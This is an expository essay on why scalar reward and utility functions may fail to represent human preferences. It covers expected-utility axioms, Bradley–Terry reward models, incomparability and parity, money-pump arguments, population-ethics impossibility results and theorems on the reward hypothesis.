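# Limits of scalar reward and utility functions as representations of human preferences

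## How preferences are turned into a single number

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, cognitive scientists use them to explain how people decide, and AI researchers use something similar, the reward function, to train machines. All three fields work on the assumption that one number per outcome describes what a person wants well enough to explain or guide choices. Critics argue that some preferences have a structure that no single number can represent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to the way AI researchers model people.

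The assumption is common in AI. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They judged that 87% of the papers rely, explicitly or implicitly, on maximizing a utility, and that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values. They drew the sample from works that cite four well-known papers, most of which are about training from human feedback, a method that maximizes a score by design. The 87% figure is therefore more representative of one large branch of alignment research than of the whole field.

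### Ranking the options

The construction starts with a preference relation, written $A \succsim B$ when a person ranks option A at least as high as option B. If $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, the person prefers neither option but is not indifferent either, which is called a preferential gap. Completeness is the assumption that there are no such gaps.

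How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that economists who follow revealed preference theory treat a preference as a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, because someone who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more worth choosing. Completeness is then a stronger assumption, because a person can choose without having made that judgement.

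A utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Transitive means that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. One way to construct the function is to order the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and number the places. The result is an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of the options, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 represent the same preferences.

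Ordinal numbers are therefore useless for weighing risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with two coin flips. One leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same and gives the second flip the higher average, 5 against 3.

### Measuring distances with lotteries

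Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking people about gambles to get numbers whose differences are meaningful. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. The person then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise. They will prefer the ticket when $p$ is close to 1 and Bangkok when $p$ is close to 0. If they are indifferent when $p$ is 70%, Bangkok gets 0.7, because $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$.

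That sum is an expected utility: the average of the utilities of an uncertain option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery $L$ that gives outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

One answer about Bangkok is enough to work out many choices the person was never asked about. For example, a ticket with even chances of Bangkok and Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.85, while a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has 0.8, so the person should prefer the first.

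All this assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility, which is a strong assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, published in 1944, replaces it with four conditions, or axioms, on the preference relation itself. The options are now lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
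2. Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third option into A and into B, at the same odds, leaves the ranking of A and B as it was.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who is willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will then pay a small sum to trade C back for A. They end up with the option they started with and less money, and the cycle can start again.

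Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Few people think they would accept any chance of death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with fruit. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Many people violate independence, even though it is hard to reject when put this way. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, an organizer draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that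 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people now choose the larger prize.

No utility function fits both answers. Put the utility of getting nothing at 0. The first answer implies

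$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500).$$

The second answer implies the reverse inequality. A defender of the axiom can restore consistency by saying that getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars is a different and worse outcome than simply getting nothing. But the more finely a theorist may divide outcomes, the fewer choices can contradict the theory.

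Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. That function is unique except for its unit and zero point. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant gives an equally good function, just as temperature can be measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. For example, $4u + 1$ gives the holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff utilities of 1, 3.8 and 5, so Bangkok is still 70% of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

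It follows that no outcome has a utility in isolation, and that "twice as much utility" is meaningless. Utilities also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers can share every preference in the example, including those over lotteries, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. The theorem does not imply that anyone computes utilities before choosing. An outside observer can represent a person's preferences with a function of this kind if and only if those preferences satisfy all the axioms. Whether human preferences satisfy them is a separate question.

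### From utilities to rewards

The holidays were single outcomes. Most things people care about unfold over time, and AI researchers usually describe them step by step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, a course of events is a sequence of states and actions, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2$ and so on up to step $T$. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the utility of the whole course is the sum:

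$$U = R(s_1, a_1) + R(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R(s_T, a_T).$$

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. An engineer who wants a machine to use little energy can minimize total cost or maximize total reward, and the machine will behave the same way. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the further off it is.

Bowling and colleagues show that any utility function over histories can be written as a sum of rewards. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history without it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history, measured from where it started. A reward defined this way can depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, which limits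 the preferences it can represent. For example, someone who stays home on Friday evening has broken their word if they had promised to visit a friend, but otherwise has done nothing wrong. If the state on Friday records only where the person is, a Markov reward function has to give both evenings the same number. A designer can fix this by including the promise in the state, but only if they thought of promises in advance. Whether rewards can express every goal, as the reward hypothesis claims, depends on restrictions like this one.

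### Scores from noisy choices

None of this yet explains how to get the numbers out of actual behaviour. People are inconsistent: they pick the apple on Monday and the banana on Tuesday. Researchers who infer preferences from choices therefore add noise, most often through a rule called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

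$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utility. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they come to pick the best option nearly every time. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Bangkok 0.7, the model predicts that the traveller picks Cardiff 57% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 10. Choices alone do not determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the utilities, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction the same.

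The rule is widely used in AI. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback to a robot, including demonstrations and comparisons, as approximately reward-maximizing choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. When a person compares two whole courses of action, the sum of step rewards replaces $U$ in the exponent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses this version of the rule to simulate short-sighted judges, who discount later steps. The true rewards could be recovered well only for a limited range of discount factors. Within that range, estimating $\beta$ from the judge's behaviour improved the result substantially.

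With just two options on offer, Boltzmann's rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

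This formula is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the original ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its usual output with a single number. They adjust it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function on the right of the Bradley–Terry formula, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they train a second language model to produce answers that score well. The November 2026 revision of the book still describes the Bradley–Terry type as the most common reward model. Some newer training takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct,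 and that reward does not represent anyone's preference.

Lambert writes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies building such functions in theory, then lists ways in which practice differs. For instance, measured preferences may not be transitive and may shift with the number of options shown. The units also differ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between two outcomes by the risks a person would run for the better one, while the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how reliably people pick the better one. Offered 101 dollars or 100, almost anyone takes the 101 almost every time, so the gap in Bradley–Terry scores is large. But hardly anyone would risk much to turn 100 dollars into 101, so the gap in utility is tiny. Training that maximizes the average score treats Bradley–Terry scores as if they were utilities.

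The model also cannot represent a preferential gap. If judges split evenly between two answers, it gives both the same score, whether the judges found the answers equally good, disagreed, or could not rank them.

### The case against the single number

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first argue that the reward function is not expressive enough. Because it is Markov, it poorly represents preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise or wanting one's life to make sense as a story, unless the state includes the relevant history.

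A natural way to avoid the limits of the step-by-step form is to define utility over entire histories. This form can express preferences about promises and life stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is too loosely constrained. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains the purchases assigns a higher value to an apple than to an orange. Another assigns 1 to this exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both fit the data perfectly, but the second is no help in predicting what the shopper will want next week. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data could single out one function. Some utility functions are also too hard to use. A person could prefer road networks that allow a round trip through every city shorter than a certain length, but checking whether a large network qualifies can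 take an enormous amount of computation.

Restricting the form of the function makes it less expressive, while loosening the form loses the link to evidence. Neither change solves the separate problem of completeness. Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a scalar reward or utility implies that the person has ranked everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this for choices between unlike goods, such as political freedom in a poor country and material security in an unfree one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of models that give each individual a complete ordering of all outcomes, the same in every context, and adds that an ordering doesn't record why the person holds it.

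Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximations of human preferences, but they grant that the approximation is useful. A full list of comparisons between possible histories would be impossibly long and offer little help in a new situation, whereas a well-designed reward function is compact. They disagree with defenders of the single scale about how much is lost in reducing preferences to one number, and about which uses of that number make the loss harmful.

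Last, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise resource rationality, a research programme they otherwise recommend. It holds that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, and its models explain many apparent mistakes by subtracting a cost of thinking from the utility of the result. They expect this approach to help with identifiability, since it rules out some far-fetched accounts of how people decide. But most of these models still represent preferences by scalar rewards, costs or utilities. Even if someone has no ranking of two careers, the model must assign each career a utility before subtracting the cost of thinking.

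## Thought experiments about options that cannot be ranked

Much of the case for preferential gaps rests on imagined choices. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better than the other. A utility function can apparently represent this by giving both careers the same number. But then a slightly higher salary from the law firm would make law the better choice, and the person may still find neither career better.

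### Two careers and a pay rise

Call the legal career $L$, the musical career $M$ and the better-paid legal career $L^+$. The philosopher Ruth Chang named the reasoning the small-improvement argument. Applied to a person's preferences, it runs as follows:

1. The person prefers neither $L$ to $M$ nor $M$ to $L$.
2. The person prefers $L^+$ to $L$, because it is the same job with more pay.
3. The person does not prefer $L^+$ to $M$.
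4. So the person is not indifferent between $L$ and $M$. If they were, the pay rise would have tipped the balance.

Suppose the legal career $L$ and the music career $M$ both have a utility of 10, and the pay rise that turns $L$ into $L^+$ adds 0.1. Then $L^+$ has a utility of 10.1 and the person should prefer it to music, which they don't. If $L$ has a utility of 9.8 instead, $L^+$ has 9.9 and no longer beats music, but the person should then prefer music to $L$, which they don't either. Whatever the numbers, $u(L) = u(M)$ and $u(L^+) > u(L)$ imply $u(L^+) > u(M)$.

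The argument is older than Raz's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of the argument about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

A defender of the single scale might answer that people don't notice small differences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell one from three and prefers three. The careers follow the same pattern, with one lump as $L$, two as $M$ and three as $L^+$. A single scale, sweetness, is enough to explain the drinker's preferences if the drinker can't taste differences below some threshold.

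The threshold explanation breaks down if a pay rise in music, $M^+$, also fails to settle the matter. Suppose the person prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than $t$. Then

$$u(L^+) \le u(M) + t < u(M^+) \le u(L) + t < u(L^+),$$

which is impossible. The $\le$ signs hold because neither improved career beats the original version of the other, and the $<$ signs hold because each pay rise is large enough to notice. The argument is therefore much stronger when it improves each career in turn.

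### Better in what respect?

The lack of a common measure for money and music would not be enough to explain the case, as Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Values are incommensurable when they cannot be measured in a shared unit, but people can often rank options that involve such values. For example, justice and mercy probably have no common unit, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

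Political legitimacy is the covering value in this comparison, meaning the standard used to compare the two options. Chang argues that every comparison needs one. Chalk is neither better nor worse than cheese until someone specifies a standard, such as their value as food. The result can also depend on the standard. A career in law may be clearly better than one in music for financial security, while neither is better for a sense of purpose. Some standards don't apply to a pair at all, as when comparing the tastiness of rotten eggs and the number nine. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and sets them aside because nobody ever has to make such a choice.

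A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, applies the distinction to training from human feedback. It recommends asking people which answer is better for humanity, a single covering value, instead of scoring answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness and then trading the two scores off. This avoids the need for an exchange rate between the scores, but the post simply assumes that people can rank the answers by the broader standard. The small-improvement argument gives reason to doubt this for at least some pairs of answers.

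Options are usually called incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang objects that this definition assumes better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare. She imagines someone who recognises only better and worse. Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person concludes that their tastiness cannot be compared, because they have overlooked equality. Chang suggests that other people have similarly overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par".

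Chang's example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small step along a single dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would prove that removing grains one at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

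Parity would make a choice between the careers easier to justify, since the person could at least say how they compare. But a utility function cannot represent parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Parity is also a claim about value, whereas a utility function represents preferences. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that account, law and music could be on a par even if everyone who considered them preferred one to the other. Arguments about which option is better therefore don't settle whether a particular person's preferences are incomplete.

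### Other explanations of the same answers

Perhaps the person does have a ranking and doesn't know it. Gustafsson defends a version of completeness that makes this easier to believe. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. Likewise, a person might have no stored ranking of two careers but be disposed to reach one when comparing them.

The person in Raz's example, though, has already compared the two careers. Ignorance explains their hesitation better than their response to the pay rise. Someone who is unsure how the careers would turn out, but expects both to be equally good, should choose the one with the pay rise. If they expect one to be better, they should already prefer it. A defender of the single scale can reply that the person doesn't know their own expectations either. That may be true, but then no answer the person gives could be evidence of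 a gap in their ranking.

Another of Raz's examples is harder to explain by ignorance. Someone offers a person a large sum to spend a month away from their spouse, and the person is indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of having such a relationship, so further reflection would not uncover a price. He also denies that companionship is worth more than money, since that would imply that everyone who leaves home for a well-paid job is irrational. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

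John Broome, a philosopher and economist, attributes these cases to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music for this person. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if "$x$ is better than $y$" is more true than "$y$ is better than $x$", then $x$ is better. He compares this to a pair of scales, where the slightest tilt shows which object is heavier. Chang replies that the analogy works only for values that can be measured in units, as weight can. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports many counterexamples to the principle.

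These objections do not refute the simpler claim that vagueness explains why the careers are hard to rank. But vagueness would still not let us assign each career a single number, because if it is indeterminate whether law ranks above music, it is also indeterminate which of many utility functions is the person's.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) give a more radical defence of completeness, based on language. In *The Case for Comparability*, they argue that of any two things the word "tasty" applies to, one must be at least as tasty as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative expression. The principle doesn't cover things the word doesn't apply to, such as the number nine. They argue that certain plainly valid inferences depend on this principle and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences.

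Dorr and colleagues start partly from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. This seemingly trivial principle makes incomparability harder to defend. Suppose the musical career were incomparable with a range of legal careers, some good and some not. If the musical career is good, it is better than the legal careers that are not. If it is not good, the good legal careers are better than it. Either way, it is comparable with some of the careers in the range. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects the arguments built on this principle. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge in a companion paper that a critic can treat the more surprising conclusions of their reasoning as grounds for giving up the principle.

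Even if they are right about "better", a person may fail to rank two options even when one is better. To rule out preferential gaps, the principle would also have to apply to phrases like "wants $x$ at least as much as $y$". This extension is natural because those phrases are comparatives too. But whether anyone's mind contains the ranking that the grammar requires is a psychological question.

Revealed preference theorists reply that the person prefers whichever job they take, regardless of what they think or feel. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) responds that people can also choose arbitrarily, and that small improvements to one option show whether they are indifferent. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will switch for an eleventh bill, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes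 with a dollar.

Even if each choice reveals a ranking, as a strict revealed-preference theorist can insist, the rankings may form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. This happens when a person picks law over music on Monday, music over better-paid law on Tuesday, and better-paid law over law on Wednesday.

Adding noise to a single scale does not solve the problem either. Suppose people choose law over music half the time and better-paid law over law 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives law and music equal scores and better-paid law a score about 4.6 points higher, so it predicts that people will choose better-paid law over music 99% of the time. If they do so only slightly more than half the time, the model is wrong.

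That prediction shows the limits of thought experiments. If we can imagine one person who gives Raz's answers, and those answers make sense, then having preferences doesn't by itself imply having complete ones. But we can't learn from an imagined case how many real people would answer that way, or how large a pay rise would have to be to decide their choice. Nearly everyone who hesitates at an extra 100 dollars a year would stop hesitating at some sum. If the gaps in people's preferences are usually narrow, a single number may be a good approximation for most purposes.

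### Trading into a loss

People can still choose when their rankings have gaps. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified as long as no available option is better, and by that test the person may take either career. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, similarly find that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

A person with gaps in their preferences can still have a firm preference between gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a puzzle that can be applied to the two careers. One ticket gives better-paid law if a fair coin lands heads and better-paid music if it lands tails. Another gives ordinary music on heads and ordinary law on tails. However the coin lands, the person has no preference between what the two tickets give. Yet the first ticket offers the same chances of the same two careers, with higher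 pay in either case. Hare argues that the person should take it. Any utility function that values the higher pay also assigns the first ticket a higher expected utility, whichever career it ranks higher.

The standard objection to gaps is that they can lead someone to lose money through a series of choices. Suppose someone owns the Fabergé egg. They swap it for the album, since they prefer neither. Then they swap the album for the egg less one dollar, again preferring neither. They now have the egg they started with and one dollar less.

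As a proof that gaps are irrational, this is weak, because nothing compels the owner to make the second swap. Gustafsson therefore constructs a sequence in which, on his assumptions, a rational owner has to pay. The owner knows all the offers in advance, and accepting any one of them ends the dealing:

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
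4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

Anyone who refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. A cautious owner, however, reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer they might accept or refuse, since they don't rank the egg against the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the album less a dollar, when they could have had the album for nothing, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to the album. So they would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing two dollars instead of one, and it can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg less a dollar. So they accept the first offer and pay a dollar to keep the egg.

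Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. One is that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, so an option the owner has already turned down should not affect what they do next.

Thornley rejects that assumption and proposes never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. An owner who follows this rule can safely refuse all four offers. By the fourth, they have turned down the album when it was free, so they will not accept the album less a dollar, and they keep the egg. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to pay at the start.

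Thornley also argues that the rule never makes people act against their preferences. Suppose the only options left are $B$ and $C$, and the rule forbids $B$ because it is worse than some option $X$ that the person turned down earlier. If $C$ were worse than $B$, it would also be worse than $X$. Both remaining options would then be worse than $X$, and a person who foresaw this would have taken $X$.

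The drawbacks of this rule are that people must remember every relevant option they have turned down and that their choices depend on that history. Suppose two people own the same album, have the same preferences and are each offered an egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. One may accept, but the other, who once traded the egg for the album, must refuse. A Markov reward cannot represent this difference unless the state includes a record of past offers.

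The rule also depends on foresight. Suppose someone gives up the egg for the album, the album burns, and a dealer then offers them the egg for a dollar. The rule forbids both accepting and refusing, because either leaves them with something worse than the egg they gave up. Thornley's proof excludes such surprises by assuming that people know the offers in advance, which they seldom do in real life.

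Broome suggests a looser policy for careers. On this policy, someone who chooses law over music also decides against any worse musical career, but can later take up a worse one without being irrational, so long as they disown the earlier choice. Chang thinks that people can commit to one of several options that are on a par, and so create a reason to stay with it. Both accounts fit careers better than they fit eggs and albums, because people usually benefit from committing to a career.

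Even if Gustafsson is right that rational people have complete preferences, actual people may not, and a utility function that describes someone has to fit the preferences they have. Thornley mainly disputes the related claim that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. If a system can protect itself by following a rule about past options, the threat of exploitation gives it little reason to complete its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on arguments like this one to propose building AI systems whose preferences no utility function represents.

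### A circle of populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving an AI system a single utility function when its decisions affect people's lives. His evidence comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The difficulty there is that confident judgements contradict each other. One of the theorems he uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions that most people find plausible:

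- Some population of equally and extremely well-off people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, does not make a population worse.
- If enough badly off people join a well-off group, the mixture is no better than an equal population of the same size, at a level between the two.
- If two equal populations are the same size, the one in which everybody is better off is better.

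The excellent population in the first condition could be a million people at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding an enormous number of people at level 1 does not make the outcome worse. Putting everyone at level 2 instead is at least as good, and raising everyone to level 3 is better. But lives at level 3 are barely worth living, so the original population should be at least as good as this last one. These comparisons form a cycle, which numerical values cannot represent, so any utility function over populations must violate at least one of the conditions.

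Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the people giving feedback share the conflicting intuitions. A learned function that ranks every outcome still has to violate one of those intuitions. He recommends building the conflict into the objective. The system could leave some pairs unranked, but he proves that at least two of the conditions must then go partly unsatisfied, because if only one comparison in the circle were unranked, the others would determine it by transitivity.

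Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. With $n$ conditions, at least one is therefore violated with a probability of at least $1/n$, which is 25% in this example.

A system with an uncertain objective still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but concedes that none of these is ideal. McCay suggests building AI models that recognise choices between incommensurable options. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower others than systems that are certain of their goals.

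Leaving pairs unranked is one response to the theorem. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to block similar arguments, in which a series of small losses in quality, each outweighed by a large gain in numbers, leads to a huge population with lives barely worth living. Another response is to keep the utility function and give up an intuition. For example, adding up everyone's welfare ranks all populations consistently, but it ranks a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives above any population of very happy people. Some philosophers accept that result. Eckersley objects that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which intuition to give up, so it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes decisions about people's lives.

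## Theorems about what a reward function can express

No utility function can represent circular preferences, like those about populations. But even preferences that a utility function can represent may not be representable by a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and those numbers must combine to give the utility of the whole course of events. Several theorems describe which preferences allow this.

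### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number over time. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They count one policy, or rule for choosing actions, as better than another if, for every history length beyond some point, it leads to a better lottery.

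If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can always be expressed as a reward at each step, but that reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee a Markov reward.

Write $t \cdot h$ for the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$, and give the empty history a utility of 0. Together with the other four axioms, the fifth amounts to this equation:

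$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount, between 0 and 1, on everything that comes after it. The discount can differ from step to step, and a discount of 0 makes everything after the step irrelevant, as when a game ends. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. Bowling and colleagues also link to a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Any remaining dispute is therefore about the axioms or about treating goals as preferences over histories.

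The equation limits how the past can affect the ranking of possible futures. Put the same step $t$ before two continuations, $A$ and $B$, and the reward for that step cancels out:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

The earlier step can shrink the difference between $A$ and $B$, or wipe it out, but it can never reverse it.

The axiom concerns only preferences between lotteries. Suppose $t$ is an hour's wait, $A$ is a concert and $B$ is a visit to the dentist. With a discount of 1, the person has to be indifferent between two coin flips. The first gives the concert after the wait on heads and the dentist immediately on tails. The second gives the dentist after the wait on heads and the concert immediately on tails. Both flips offer the same chances of a concert, a dentist visit and a wait, and differ only in which event the wait delays, so the person must not care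 about that difference. A discount below 1 changes the odds in the two lotteries but keeps the same pattern.

Many people enjoy looking forward to a concert and dread a visit to the dentist. For them, waiting makes the good event better and the bad one worse, so the difference between the two grows with delay. Representing such preferences would take a discount factor above 1. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) allows for this by replacing the fifth axiom with memorylessness, which requires a person to rank the possible continuations from a given state in the same way whatever happened before. The result is a reward for each step and a multiplier on the future that can be any positive number. A stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to be 1, which leaves the plain sum of rewards.

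When the five axioms hold, it takes few questions to find the rewards and discounts. Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure that needs only histories one or two steps long. If one day at the beach is worth 10 and two in a row are worth 18, the discount for a beach day is $18/10 - 1 = 0.8$.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about meaning. *The Syntax and Semantics of Goals* (2026) classes the step from goals to preferences over histories, and from there to preferences over policies, as semantic axioms. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) questions whether preferences over histories should satisfy independence, since people often judge what happened by what might have happened instead. For example, someone who wins nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 judges that outcome against the money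 they could have had.

### A promise the state does not record

A trader has goods in her warehouse. On Monday she either promises them to a customer or says nothing. On Tuesday she either delivers them or keeps them. She prefers to deliver them if she has promised them, and to keep them otherwise.

These preferences are complete and consistent, and a utility function can represent them. It could assign 3 to keeping the goods without having promised them, 2 to promising and delivering them, 1 to delivering them without a promise, and 0 to breaking the promise.

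Now suppose that Tuesday's state records only that the goods are in the warehouse. A Markov reward then has one number for delivering, $r(D)$, and one for keeping, $r(K)$, whatever happened on Monday. Let $\gamma_P$ be the discount after a promise and $\gamma_N$ the discount after saying nothing. The trader's preferences require

$$\gamma_P\,[r(D) - r(K)] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_N\,[r(K) - r(D)] > 0.$$

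Neither discount can be negative, so the first inequality implies $r(D) > r(K)$ and the second implies $r(K) > r(D)$. Letting the discount vary from step to step doesn't remove the contradiction, because one of the two discounts would have to be negative.

One extra bit of memory, recording in Tuesday's state whether the trader made a promise, solves the problem. There are then four combinations of state and action, and each can have its own reward. The designer can set Monday's rewards to 0, use no discount, and copy the four utilities into Tuesday's rewards.

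Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use an abstract example with the same structure, in which what the agent wants to do next depends on how it reached its current state. They think it is reasonable to rule out such preferences. They argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures. Promises are a good counterexample. Suppose the trader made her promise in private to someone who has since died. Nobody will ever complain if she breaks it, so the state doesn't need to include the promise to predict the future, but she may still think she ought to keep it.

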